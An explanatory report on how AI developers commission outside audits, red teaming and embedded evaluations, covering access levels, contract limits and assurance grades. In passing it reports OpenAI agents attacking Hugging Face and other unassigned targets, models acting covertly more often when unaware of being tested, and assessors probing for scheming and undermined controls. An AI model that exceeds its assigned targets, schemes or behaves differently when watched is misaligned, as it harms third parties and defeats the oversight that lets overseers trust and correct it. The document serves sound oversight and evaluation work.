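# Third-party audits and evaluations commissioned by AI companies: how they work and what they can establish

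## What a commissioned assessment is and who takes part

A third-party assessment of an AI system is a test, review or audit by an organisation other than the company that built the system. It is a *commissioned assessment* if that company (the *developer*) hired or invited the outside organisation (the *assessor*) to do it. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic commission assessments mostly for *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. Assessors look mainly for severe dangers. For example, they may test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it would break into computer systems that nobody asked it to attack.

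The practice is only a few years old and has no settled form. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a long proposal for how such checks should work, developers who show outsiders non-public information typically do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. People also use the word "audit" for both a few days' attempts to trick a chatbot and an inspection of a company's internal records, though a reader can conclude far less from the chatbot test.

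### Why developers ask outsiders

An outsider can use a developer's products and read what it publishes, but Brundage and colleagues point out that published material rarely gives the exact conditions of a test, and that a reader cannot tell whether the company softened or left out bad results. Publishing everything would not solve this, because some details would help thieves and attackers, and only specialists could understand much of the rest.

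Developers also have reasons to judge themselves kindly. A company that has spent heavily on a model, and whose rivals are about to release theirs, will be somewhat tempted to read an ambiguous test as a pass. Miles Brundage, the proposal's lead author, who worked at OpenAI for seven years, says that without outside pressure the companies "kind of write their own rules" (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*).

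The developers' own account overlaps with this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the main reason for bringing in outsiders is secrecy. The company wants to answer publicly for its decisions, but it holds information that could help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows the information to assessors and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. Developers also use outsiders because they lack some of the skills themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, notes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside help is particularly useful in highly specialised or classified areas, where a company may have neither the data nor the experts.

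AI companies may also come under commercial pressure to commission audits. Brundage expects large customers, insurers and investors to start demanding audits before they buy from, insure or fund these companies, though in January 2026 this was mostly a forecast.

Inspectors in older industries classify checks by who does them. In a *first-party* check, the maker examines its own product, as a developer does with its in-house safety tests. A *second-party* check comes from a customer or someone acting for one, such as a bank that tries out a model before letting its staff use it. A *third-party* check comes from a body that is neither maker nor buyer. Commissioned assessments are third-party checks, though the label fits somewhat awkwardly because the developer chose the assessor. It fits worst when the assessor is closer to a contractor, doing testing that the developer has no staff for.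 The Frontier Model Forum calls this "supplementation" and says that it has less to do with evaluating safety claims than with adding expertise or capacity.

### Five kinds of work that people call audits

The table separates the kinds of work by what the assessor needs, what the assessor produces and what stays unexamined.

| Kind | What goes in | What comes out | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
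| Model evaluation | A model, a set of tasks, a scoring method | Scores, or a rate at which the model does something | The company's conduct; abilities that the tasks fail to draw out |
| Red teaming | A model, usually with its safeguards on, and experts trying to make it fail | A list of failures and how to trigger them | Failures that nobody found; how often failures occur in ordinary use |
| Review of a risk report | The developer's written argument, often with internal documents and interviews | An opinion on whether the evidence supports the conclusions | New measurements, unless the reviewer adds some |
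| Audit | Stated criteria, the developer's claims, non-public records and systems | Findings on whether the claims hold and the practices meet the criteria | Whether the criteria are strict enough; changes after the audit |
| Certification | A published standard and evidence of meeting it | A certificate, usually for a fixed period | Everything outside the standard |

In this report, an *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has run many. It estimated "time horizons" for three of Anthropic's Claude models released in 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Each estimate describes one model's performance on one collection of software tasks, and does not show whether the company guards the model against theft. It may also describe only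 a *checkpoint*, a version of the model saved partway through training, which can differ from the version customers later get. A model can also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, a problem known as *evaluation awareness*.

In red teaming, experts attack the model, or the filters around it, with tricks that a criminal might use. One working attack proves that the safeguard can fail. If the experts find none, that is much weaker evidence that the safeguard works, and its weight depends on who tried, for how long and with what access.

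A *risk report* is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its models are. It usually refers to *thresholds*, levels of capability or risk at which the developer has said it will act. It may also follow a *risk taxonomy*, a list of risk categories that the company uses to decide what to assess and how to organise the results. Some organisations also summarise their ratings in a *risk heat map*, a coloured grid that usually plots likelihood against severity. The reviewer checks whether the report's argument holds. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report that Anthropic wrote in 2025, it drew on non-public evidence from the company: existing internal materials, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. Such a review can expose a weak inference or an unstated assumption. It is poor at catching a bug in the original test, which tends to show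 up only when someone runs the test again.

An *audit* checks a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria, using non-public information. Brundage and colleagues want it to cover the whole company, because a model can do harm before any customer uses it. Their auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction. They would examine computing hardware and decision-making as well as software. Because audits differ in depth, the proposal gives each one an *assurance level*, a grade for how much confidence it supports and how far it relies on the developer's word. This definition is demanding, and some of its contributors work at organisations that perform assessments and would get more work if developers adopted it. Its core still seems right, because auditors need criteria to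 judge a developer against and can check little from public information alone.

Certification goes further by turning the result into a pass that a buyer can rely on without reading the report. This works for electrical goods because the industry agrees on the tests. No such agreement existed for the dangerous capabilities of frontier models in August 2025, when the Frontier Model Forum acknowledged that the lack of technical standards made assessors' results hard to compare. A company's management procedures can still be certified under those conditions, but a certificate that a model is safe would have very little to support it.

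Commissioned assessments can serve different purposes. Suppose a developer reports that its model falls just short of a threshold for doing AI research unaided. An assessor might rerun the developer's tests, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "confirmation", and may find a scoring error. An assessor might instead design new tests, which the Forum calls "robustness", and may show that the original tests were too easy to pass or so hard that they wouldn't give warning. In either case the developer can say in a press release that an independent expert evaluated the model, so it helps to check the purpose of the assessment before reading the result.

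### Developer, assessor and reader

The developer and the assessor sign a contract, but the published report is supposed to inform people outside that contract: customers, insurers, officials, and anyone the model's failures might hurt. These readers seldom see everything the assessor wrote. Developers can ask for information to be removed from the public version, a practice called *redaction*, which can leave readers with a conclusion and only part of the evidence for it.

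Assessors include non-profits, specialist firms and consultancies. Non-profits have had the most visible role. METR, which focuses on what AI agents can do on their own, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, a large sum for such a research group. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats. Specialist firms, many of them from computer security, sell red teaming and tests of hacking skill. Consultancies have become involved more recently, and Anthropic named Accenture as an evaluator in October 2026. Anthropic also said that it was in early talks with Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models that OpenAI's agents had broken into that summer.

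Few people have both the consultancies' knowledge of how to inspect an organisation and the non-profits' knowledge of how models misbehave. Brundage proposes mixed teams, which might combine staff from an audit firm, a security-testing company and a safety non-profit, perhaps with an academic. Kahn notes that people with the right skills often get lucrative offers from the developers.

Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test models, but developers do not hire them. The US arrangement is also voluntary. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a framework that the White House discussed with four developers in August 2026, under which a company may submit a model for government testing up to 30 days before release. A company can decline government tests, as it can commissioned ones, but the two differ in who employs the testers and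 whom the testers answer to.

### From early tests to the White House Accord

ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release in early 2023. The team became a separate organisation, METR, around the end of that year. By then, people had come to believe that METR had some official role monitoring the leading companies and would speak up if it saw anything alarming. METR published a correction saying it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight or accountability. It had done its early work under non-disclosure agreements and without the access that a proper evaluation needs.

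METR and Anthropic staff have publicly disagreed about what is holding back strong audits. One Anthropic employee knew of no outside body that could yet perform one, and thought it unfair to blame the company for not having one. METR replied that it was limited less by its own capacity or expertise than by developers' willingness to share access and information. It listed several things developers could already allow with little effort, such as embedding a METR employee in the company to observe its processes.

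In January 2026 Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside auditing and works on standards for it. AVERI does no audits itself. Kahn reports that it had raised $7.5 million of a planned $13 million from donors that included an AI insurance company and current and former employees of frontier developers.

In September 2026, Anthropic made it company policy to have *embedded assessors*, whose staff work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), committed Anthropic to this immediately and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. He was worried because AI was speeding up AI development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had set them. Embedded assessors would verify that a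 developer keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as test the finished ones. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the assessors would have a permanent place there and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. In the same week as the pledge, an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives.

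Amodei compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which officials sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison slightly overstates the assessors' authority, because bank supervisors have legal powers and a bank cannot remove them, whereas Anthropic's assessors are there at the company's invitation. Amodei seems to accept this point, since his follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), lists embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

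On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The grand name means little here: "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. The text is about a page long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it recommends to companies that train and deploy frontier models:

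- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these.

The accord's external layer is looser than Amodei's pledge, although he later described the accord as advocating similar steps. In Mascellino's account, it calls for an outside check of the controls but does not require anyone to work inside the company. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also covers two very different jobs. On a plain reading, a capability test alone would not meet the requirement, because it measures the model rather than the controls.

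Nothing in the accord is enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as formalised self-regulation. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had already said in July that everyone at the frontier favoured third-party testing (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports a complaint by New York legislator Alex Bores that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in Massachusetts and other states.

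Anthropic was the first to act on its pledge. By mid-October, six METR employees had company equipment and space in its offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that the company could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them.

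## How a company chooses an assessor and sets the scope

A developer makes most of the decisions that limit an assessment before testing begins. It decides whether to invite an assessor, what to ask them to examine, and which models to show them. A company can set these limits in good faith, since it has secrets to protect and its staff are busy. But the findings apply only within those limits, and readers often don't know what the limits were.

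### What prompts an assessment

Companies have usually commissioned assessments when releasing a new model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outsiders often tested the final checkpoint shortly before the public got the model. Apollo Research, an assessor that specialises in *scheming* (AI models covertly working against their developers), objects that such a test comes too late to prevent harm during development. For example, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

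Developers also build some models only for their own use, and tests triggered by a release never cover them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper written mostly at the policy institute GovAI, gives this as one reason for putting assessors inside the company.

In its 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, describes outside assessment as particularly valuable when a model is approaching or has reached a dangerous threshold, or when the company is relying on a new kind of safeguard. For a model far below any threshold, the Forum thinks a targeted check of the company's own tests may be enough. This is a reasonable way to use scarce expert time, but the company judges from its own tests how close the model is to a threshold. A company that underestimates its model's capabilities will therefore also tend to order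 the lightest outside check.

Incidents can also prompt an assessment. After the Hugging Face attack, the research groups METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate how the agents had behaved. Reviews like this focus on a clear failure, but they happen only after the harm. They also depend on the developer to report the problem, because many warning signs are visible only from inside the company.

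Charnock and colleagues worry most about one-off reviews that happen whenever the developer feels ready. Companies may be more willing to commission a review when they expect a good result, and published reviews would then make the industry look better than it is. Charnock and colleagues would rather have assessors present continuously. Where that isn't feasible yet, they suggest regular reviews with extra ones after major changes, and they also discuss unannounced spot checks like those nuclear inspectors make.

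METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as companies rather than assessing a particular model, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. This schedule stops a company from timing the assessment to suit a product launch, although each company still chose whether to take part.

### Picking the assessor

The Forum acknowledged in 2025 that few organisations could do this work rigorously and securely, and companies name the same few assessors repeatedly in their announcements. One reason is that an assessor has to convince the developer that its secrets will be safe. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to each unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". It also has new staff practise not giving anything away under mock questioning. Much of this would be expensive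 for a small newcomer.

Developers also tend to know their assessors already. Apollo had worked with OpenAI to test its anti-scheming training before agreeing in November 2026 to assess OpenAI's models. Such experience saves the assessor weeks of learning how the systems work, but it also means the assessor starts with some of the company's assumptions.

The developer's choice of assessor can extend to individual staff. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, says it accepted terms under which OpenAI had to approve each staff member Transluce sent and could screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are fair grounds for refusing someone, but they are broad enough that a company could also use them to exclude a critic.

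*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI prefers to divide the work among several assessors according to their expertise. A group that is good at reading training data may know little about network security, so some division makes sense. But each assessor can then vouch only for its own part. If a model learns a bad behavior in training and the monitoring system cannot detect it, two competent assessors could each report accurately and both miss the danger.

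### Wording the question

In OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company lists three forms of outside assessment. Each asks a different question:

- In an *independent evaluation*, the assessor uses its own methods to reach a conclusion about some ability, such as hacking or working for a long time without help.
- In a *methodology review*, the assessor examines how the company tested the model and how it interpreted the results.
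- In *subject-matter expert probing*, specialists try the model on realistic tasks from their own field and record their judgements in a survey.

OpenAI used a methodology review for gpt-oss, its family of models that anyone can download and retrain. It wanted to know whether a criminal could retrain one to be dangerously good at biology or hacking. OpenAI did the retraining itself and asked outside assessors to criticise the method, because few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment to repeat such an experiment. The review took several weeks. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to the assessors' comments and gave reasons for the recommendations it turned down. Because the assessors did not rerun the experiment, they could endorse only its design.

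Expert probing can give only an informed guess about how much a model would help a novice. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave biology experts a version of each model that answers any request, even a harmful one. The experts invented their own scenarios and scored how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a less experienced person. To measure a novice's gain directly, OpenAI would have to watch novices attempt the scenarios.

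By September 2026, OpenAI was basing its questions for assessors on *safety claims*. Constantin explains that a safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, and that it should state its assumptions and the conditions it covers. A *safety case* combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity. OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence is sound and whether its staff followed the conditions in the safety case.

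Questions in this form get clearer answers than a general request to look for problems. The weakness is that the company writes the claims. Suppose an assessor confirms that training did not reward a model for deceiving people. The model might still have learned to deceive from something else, and nobody has to check for that unless another claim covers it. OpenAI also asks assessors to challenge its assumptions and look for risks it has missed, but they can do so only if they have time left after checking the listed claims.

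### Which models, how many people and how long

By default, OpenAI gives assessors models that it intends to release or that are ready for use, according to its 2025 post. It provides more access, such as versions with fewer safeguards, when a test requires it. The company chooses the version and may keep training the model after the test.

Assessors have so far had little time for the work. Charnock and colleagues give figures for the first two on-site visits. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI grew from two days to six after OpenAI let the investigators return to clear up questions and fix weaknesses in their draft. Even then, they could not query the model involved. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents,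 which were often unreliable. By comparison, the US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every plant.

A fixed end date lets both sides plan. It also discourages an assessor from following up something odd that appears in the last week, because the agreed tests might then go unfinished. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a review could instead run until the assessor has completed a set list of tests or has enough evidence to answer each question, perhaps with a maximum length. That would make the schedule somewhat less predictable for the developer, and the two sides might disagree about how much evidence is enough.

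### Secrecy, the draft and the end of the work

OpenAI's 2025 post includes excerpts from its contracts with assessors, which companies seldom publish. One excerpt treats the assessor's work product and the contract's terms as confidential. Another lets the assessor use its work in academic publications only if OpenAI first approves the text in writing. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Several assessors, including METR and Apollo, have published reports after such a review.

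If the terms of a contract like this are secret, even an honest assessor cannot tell readers how those terms limited the work unless the company agrees. The excerpts also treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, so an assessor may have more freedom to publish once the model is out, after the company has already decided to release it. One excerpt ends most confidentiality duties after two years, which is a long time in this industry.

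Assessors also restrict what they themselves disclose. METR's policy, as of February 2026, is that staff should not comment on developers based on non-public information. METR also warns them that even confirming that it *lacks* access to something can reveal information. Companies that work with METR have good reason to want this confidentiality, but it means that outsiders can't infer from METR's silence about a new model whether the developer let METR test it.

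The developer normally reads a draft of the report before it is published. The principles that OpenAI published in September 2026 give companies time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions. Computer security researchers commonly allow a similar delay, because attackers can use a published description of an unrepaired flaw. But the length of the delay matters, because if a company can postpone a finding until after it launches a model, the finding cannot affect the public debate about the launch.

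A fixed-term engagement ends on the agreed date unless both sides extend it. Charnock and colleagues also discuss an *exit clause*, which would let the developer block publication of the findings but still tell the public the purpose and dates of the review. This might persuade a nervous developer to take part. They accept that it would also let the developer hide a bad result, although readers could infer something from the missing report. They want both sides to agree on access rights in advance so that the developer can't cut off access partway through.

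Even a well-drafted contract leaves the developer with one advantage, because it decides whether to invite the same assessor again.

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

OpenAI's first embedded assessments show how the choices of assessor and scope work together. On 12 September 2026, soon after Anthropic's pledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Their work concentrates on *alignment*, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend, and on safeguards during training and internal use. This phase mostly excludes customers' misuse of released models.

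Apollo Research is asking the broadest question. It is sending six people to work within OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). That is about 24 person-months, much more than METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March. The team will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and will test four claims on the subject. Apollo will publish one report on whether training encouraged such behaviour and another on whether it occurs in tests or internal use and whether anyone would notice.

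METR has a narrower main task but more freedom in carrying it out. According to the scope quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. The largest run is a sensible place to start, since new behaviour may well show up there first, but finding nothing wrong there would not clear the company's other runs. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, which would test the company's monitoring.

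For six weeks from early December, Transluce will review how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Its staff will work with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, so the public report will cover only released models. This is a serious gap because the Hugging Face attack came out of internal testing. The unredacted findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, so somebody outside OpenAI's management will at least see them.

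Goodfire's job looks different from the other three. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, and its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience, although Goodfire will publish some lessons along the way. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement seems "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", and it fits what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation better than independent checking. Although the work may well make OpenAI's models safer, it gives outsiders less reason to believe the models are safe than independent checking would.

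### What Apollo may publish

Apollo's publication terms are less restrictive than those in the 2025 contract excerpts. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Apollo calls this right to describe the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the deal. Transluce has a similar right to disclose restrictions that meaningfully affected its conclusions.

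The terms are stricter about what Apollo's staff learn by talking to OpenAI employees. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the system's records and publish what it found. If the records were unclear, it would have to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

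There is a fair argument for this rule, since people misremember things and a company shouldn't have to answer in public for every offhand remark by one employee. But conversations are most useful for learning things that nobody wrote down. Charnock and colleagues note that staff may reveal concerns they have never raised with management. An assessor would find those remarks the hardest to confirm from documents.

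OpenAI also keeps a list of employees with whom Apollo may talk freely. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation. An employee worried about a manager might well keep quiet.

### Does this meet Altman's pledge?

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She doubted that someone who had no Slack access and could talk only to approved colleagues resembled an employee.

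Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but he concludes that the programme falls short of what Altman promised. He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, which is much less demanding, and did not mention the September pledge.

OpenAI has replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, argued that they were getting deep access to "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use", and that this access was chosen for its relevance to the main safety claims. Companies also have practical reasons to limit access. Internal messages mix safety discussions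 with personal matters and business plans, and each additional person who can see a company's training methods might leak them.

The critics are right about the pledge itself. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and Apollo calls its own project a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations. Apollo had argued seven weeks earlier that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to that standard, though it also has restrictions.

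Whether limited access is enough depends on the assessor's task. METR can probably look for bad behaviour in one training run without access to employees' Slack messages. An assessor looking for problems that OpenAI never thought to ask about needs to explore freely, but at present it has to ask permission. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers grant every request unless they have a specific reason to refuse, which they would share with the assessor. Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI decides which requests to grant, though Transluce can take a disagreement to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The two organisations plan a broader assessment in early 2027, with details still to be settled.

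## What the assessor is allowed to see

An assessor's access determines which of a developer's claims it can check and which it has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues looked at practice up to December 2025 and found that most outside testers could only send a model inputs and read its outputs, as any customer can. Engineers call this *black-box* access. *White-box* access lets a tester examine and alter the model's internal workings, and *grey-box* access falls in between.

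### The ladder of access

The table runs roughly from the least revealing kind of access to the most.

| What the assessor gets | A claim it can check | A claim it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | The product refuses a particular set of dangerous requests | The model would be harmless if the safeguards failed |
| The model without its safety filters | The model cannot give much help with a dangerous task even when nothing blocks it | The company will keep the filters switched on |
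| Raw reasoning text | The model did not remark that it was being tested | The model did not notice the test without saying so |
| Model internals and training checkpoints | A bad habit was absent from earlier versions too | The company has handed over every version that matters |
| Internal documents and logs | The company followed its own release procedure | The records are complete |
| Staff interviews | Staff understand the written policy and apply it | The people interviewed spoke frankly |
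| Employee-like access | The company's monitoring covers the AI agents that its staff really use | Nobody is deliberately hiding anything |

Companies can skip rungs. An assessor might interview a dozen employees without ever seeing the inside of a model.

A test of the public product tests the model and its filters together. If the product refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, the assessor can't tell whether the model couldn't answer or a filter blocked the question. Someone who stole the model could run it without the filters, so an assessor needs the unfiltered version to estimate the worst case.

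Raw reasoning text is what a model writes as it works towards an answer, and a model that suspects it is being tested sometimes says so there. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, describes an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI edited this text in OpenAI's o3 model and measured how often the model acted covertly. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed o3's remarks about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks. A tester with ordinary access could have measured how often o3 acted covertly, but could not have edited its reasoning to find out how much its good behaviour depended on suspecting a test.

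A model may also suspect that it is being tested without writing this down. Anthropic looked for such suspicion in its Mythos Preview model by examining *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it produces an answer. The model mentioned being tested in 0.8% of cases, while its activations showed unspoken signs of suspicion in 6.5%. An assessor who read only the model's reasoning would have missed most of these signs. Anthropic produced both figures, and an outsider without access to the activations would have to take the larger one on trust.

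Apollo Research proposes that outsiders get the same kind of access as the company's own testers, unless the company can show that they don't need it or that something else works as well. This is practical because the company has already built the tools. But if the company's own tests are shallow, outsiders would be entitled only to the same shallow access. Apollo therefore also wants a minimum that includes the model's raw reasoning, its activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and permission to *fine-tune* the model (train it a little further).

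Assessors use documents and interviews to check the many claims in a risk report that are about the company rather than the model. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its August report and a large amount of other non-public data. METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. A reader of the public report would have had much less evidence for disputing whether the models had crossed it.

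### Why developers hold things back

Each higher level of access gives the assessor more secrets to protect, and attackers have already targeted assessors. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 someone stole a key to its account for using public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed its public-facing systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither attack reached sensitive information, but it treated both as near-misses and increased its spending on security. A developer could reasonably cite these incidents when it refuses to let its most valuable files leave its premises. It may also worry that an assessor who works for several competitors will carry ideas from one to another.

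Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to reduce these risks without refusing access. The assessor can work on the developer's premises or on a laptop the developer monitors. Companies planning a merger use a similar method, letting a small isolated team study confidential records that nobody else on the buyer's side may see.

Software can also protect both parties during a test. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a system that runs the test inside a sealed area of a computer chip, so that the developer can keep its model secret and the tester can keep its questions secret. As of January 2026, they had tried this only with small models that no customer was using. Google DeepMind has since tried something similar, which *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes as a way to build trust in tests of proprietary models.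 Such methods suit a fixed set of questions with scorable answers, but they would help much less when an assessor needs to read meeting notes or follow up on a strange remark.

### What a test of one model leaves out

An assessor can test a company's best-known chatbot thoroughly, report the results accurately and still leave readers with the wrong idea of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*, which means treating one part of the company as if it represented the whole. They describe four ways it can happen:

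- The company runs other models that nobody outside has tested. Its staff may use a research version with broader permissions than any customer gets.
- The company changes the product after the test. It can loosen a filter or connect the chatbot to a new tool without altering the model underneath.
- Safe parts combine into something unsafe. A model may refuse harmful requests in a chat window but cause harm when other software has it carry out a long series of actions.
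- The company protects its public service well but stores the model's files badly. A thief who copied the files could ignore every safeguard that the assessor had tested.

The error can also make a company look worse than it is, because strong controls can make a model with alarming abilities fairly safe to use. In both cases, the assessor needs to see how the company runs the model as well as what the model can do.

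Examining a whole company is slow and expensive, and Brundage and colleagues accept that it is hard in practice. A narrow test is still useful if the assessor reports what it left out. A company can mislead readers by quoting the favourable result without those limits.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels*, numbered AAL-1 to AAL-4. The costs in the table are their estimates, which they call very uncertain.

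| Level | What the audit covers | What rests on the developer's word | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | One AI system, for a few weeks to a few months, with black-box access to several versions and a little internal information | Most of what the company says about itself, including how it trained the model | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | One or more systems and the company's wider practices, for months, with grey-box access, samples of logs, decision records and interviews | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | About $1 million or more |
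| AAL-3 (high) | The whole company, for years, with white-box access and authority to examine anything | Very little, provided that the auditors' monitoring tools work | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | The whole company, continuously, including its computer hardware, with unannounced inspections | Almost nothing | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor can catch obvious problems, such as a dangerous ability that appears in standard tests. The auditor could fairly report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, checks whether staff followed the release procedure, and confirms that the model it examined is the one customers are using.

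Auditors at these two levels look for mistakes and carelessness, and would probably miss a determined effort to mislead them. An AAL-3 audit should uncover most concealment, including a major training run that the company never disclosed. AAL-4 should hold up even if a rich and highly motivated company tries to cheat. The authors borrowed that standard from arms control, and they suggest the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

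Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 "the peak of current practices" because even the best outside work in 2025 was usually a one-off look at a particular system, and the auditor took most of the company's statements at face value. They count METR's review of Anthropic's pilot risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. Such work would not qualify as an audit in some other industries, but they include it because it is better evidence than a company's self-assessment. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 would be achievable by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and better ways to protect trade secrets.

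The January 2026 paper judged AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible for now. To rule out a secret training run, an auditor must account for how the company uses its computing power, which is technically hard to do well. AAL-3 also requires automated monitoring that runs for years and several accredited auditors paid by someone other than the company. The field has no accreditation scheme, so the paper proposes one. For AAL-4, auditors would inspect the hardware itself and take some samples apart to look for tampering, and governments would probably have to be involved. The paper estimated that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by the end of that year, but it labelled both dates uncertain.

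The grade measures the auditor's confidence in its findings rather than the company's safety. An auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor. A reader who sees only an "AAL-2" label learns how thoroughly the auditor investigated but not what it found.

### Why the finished model is too late

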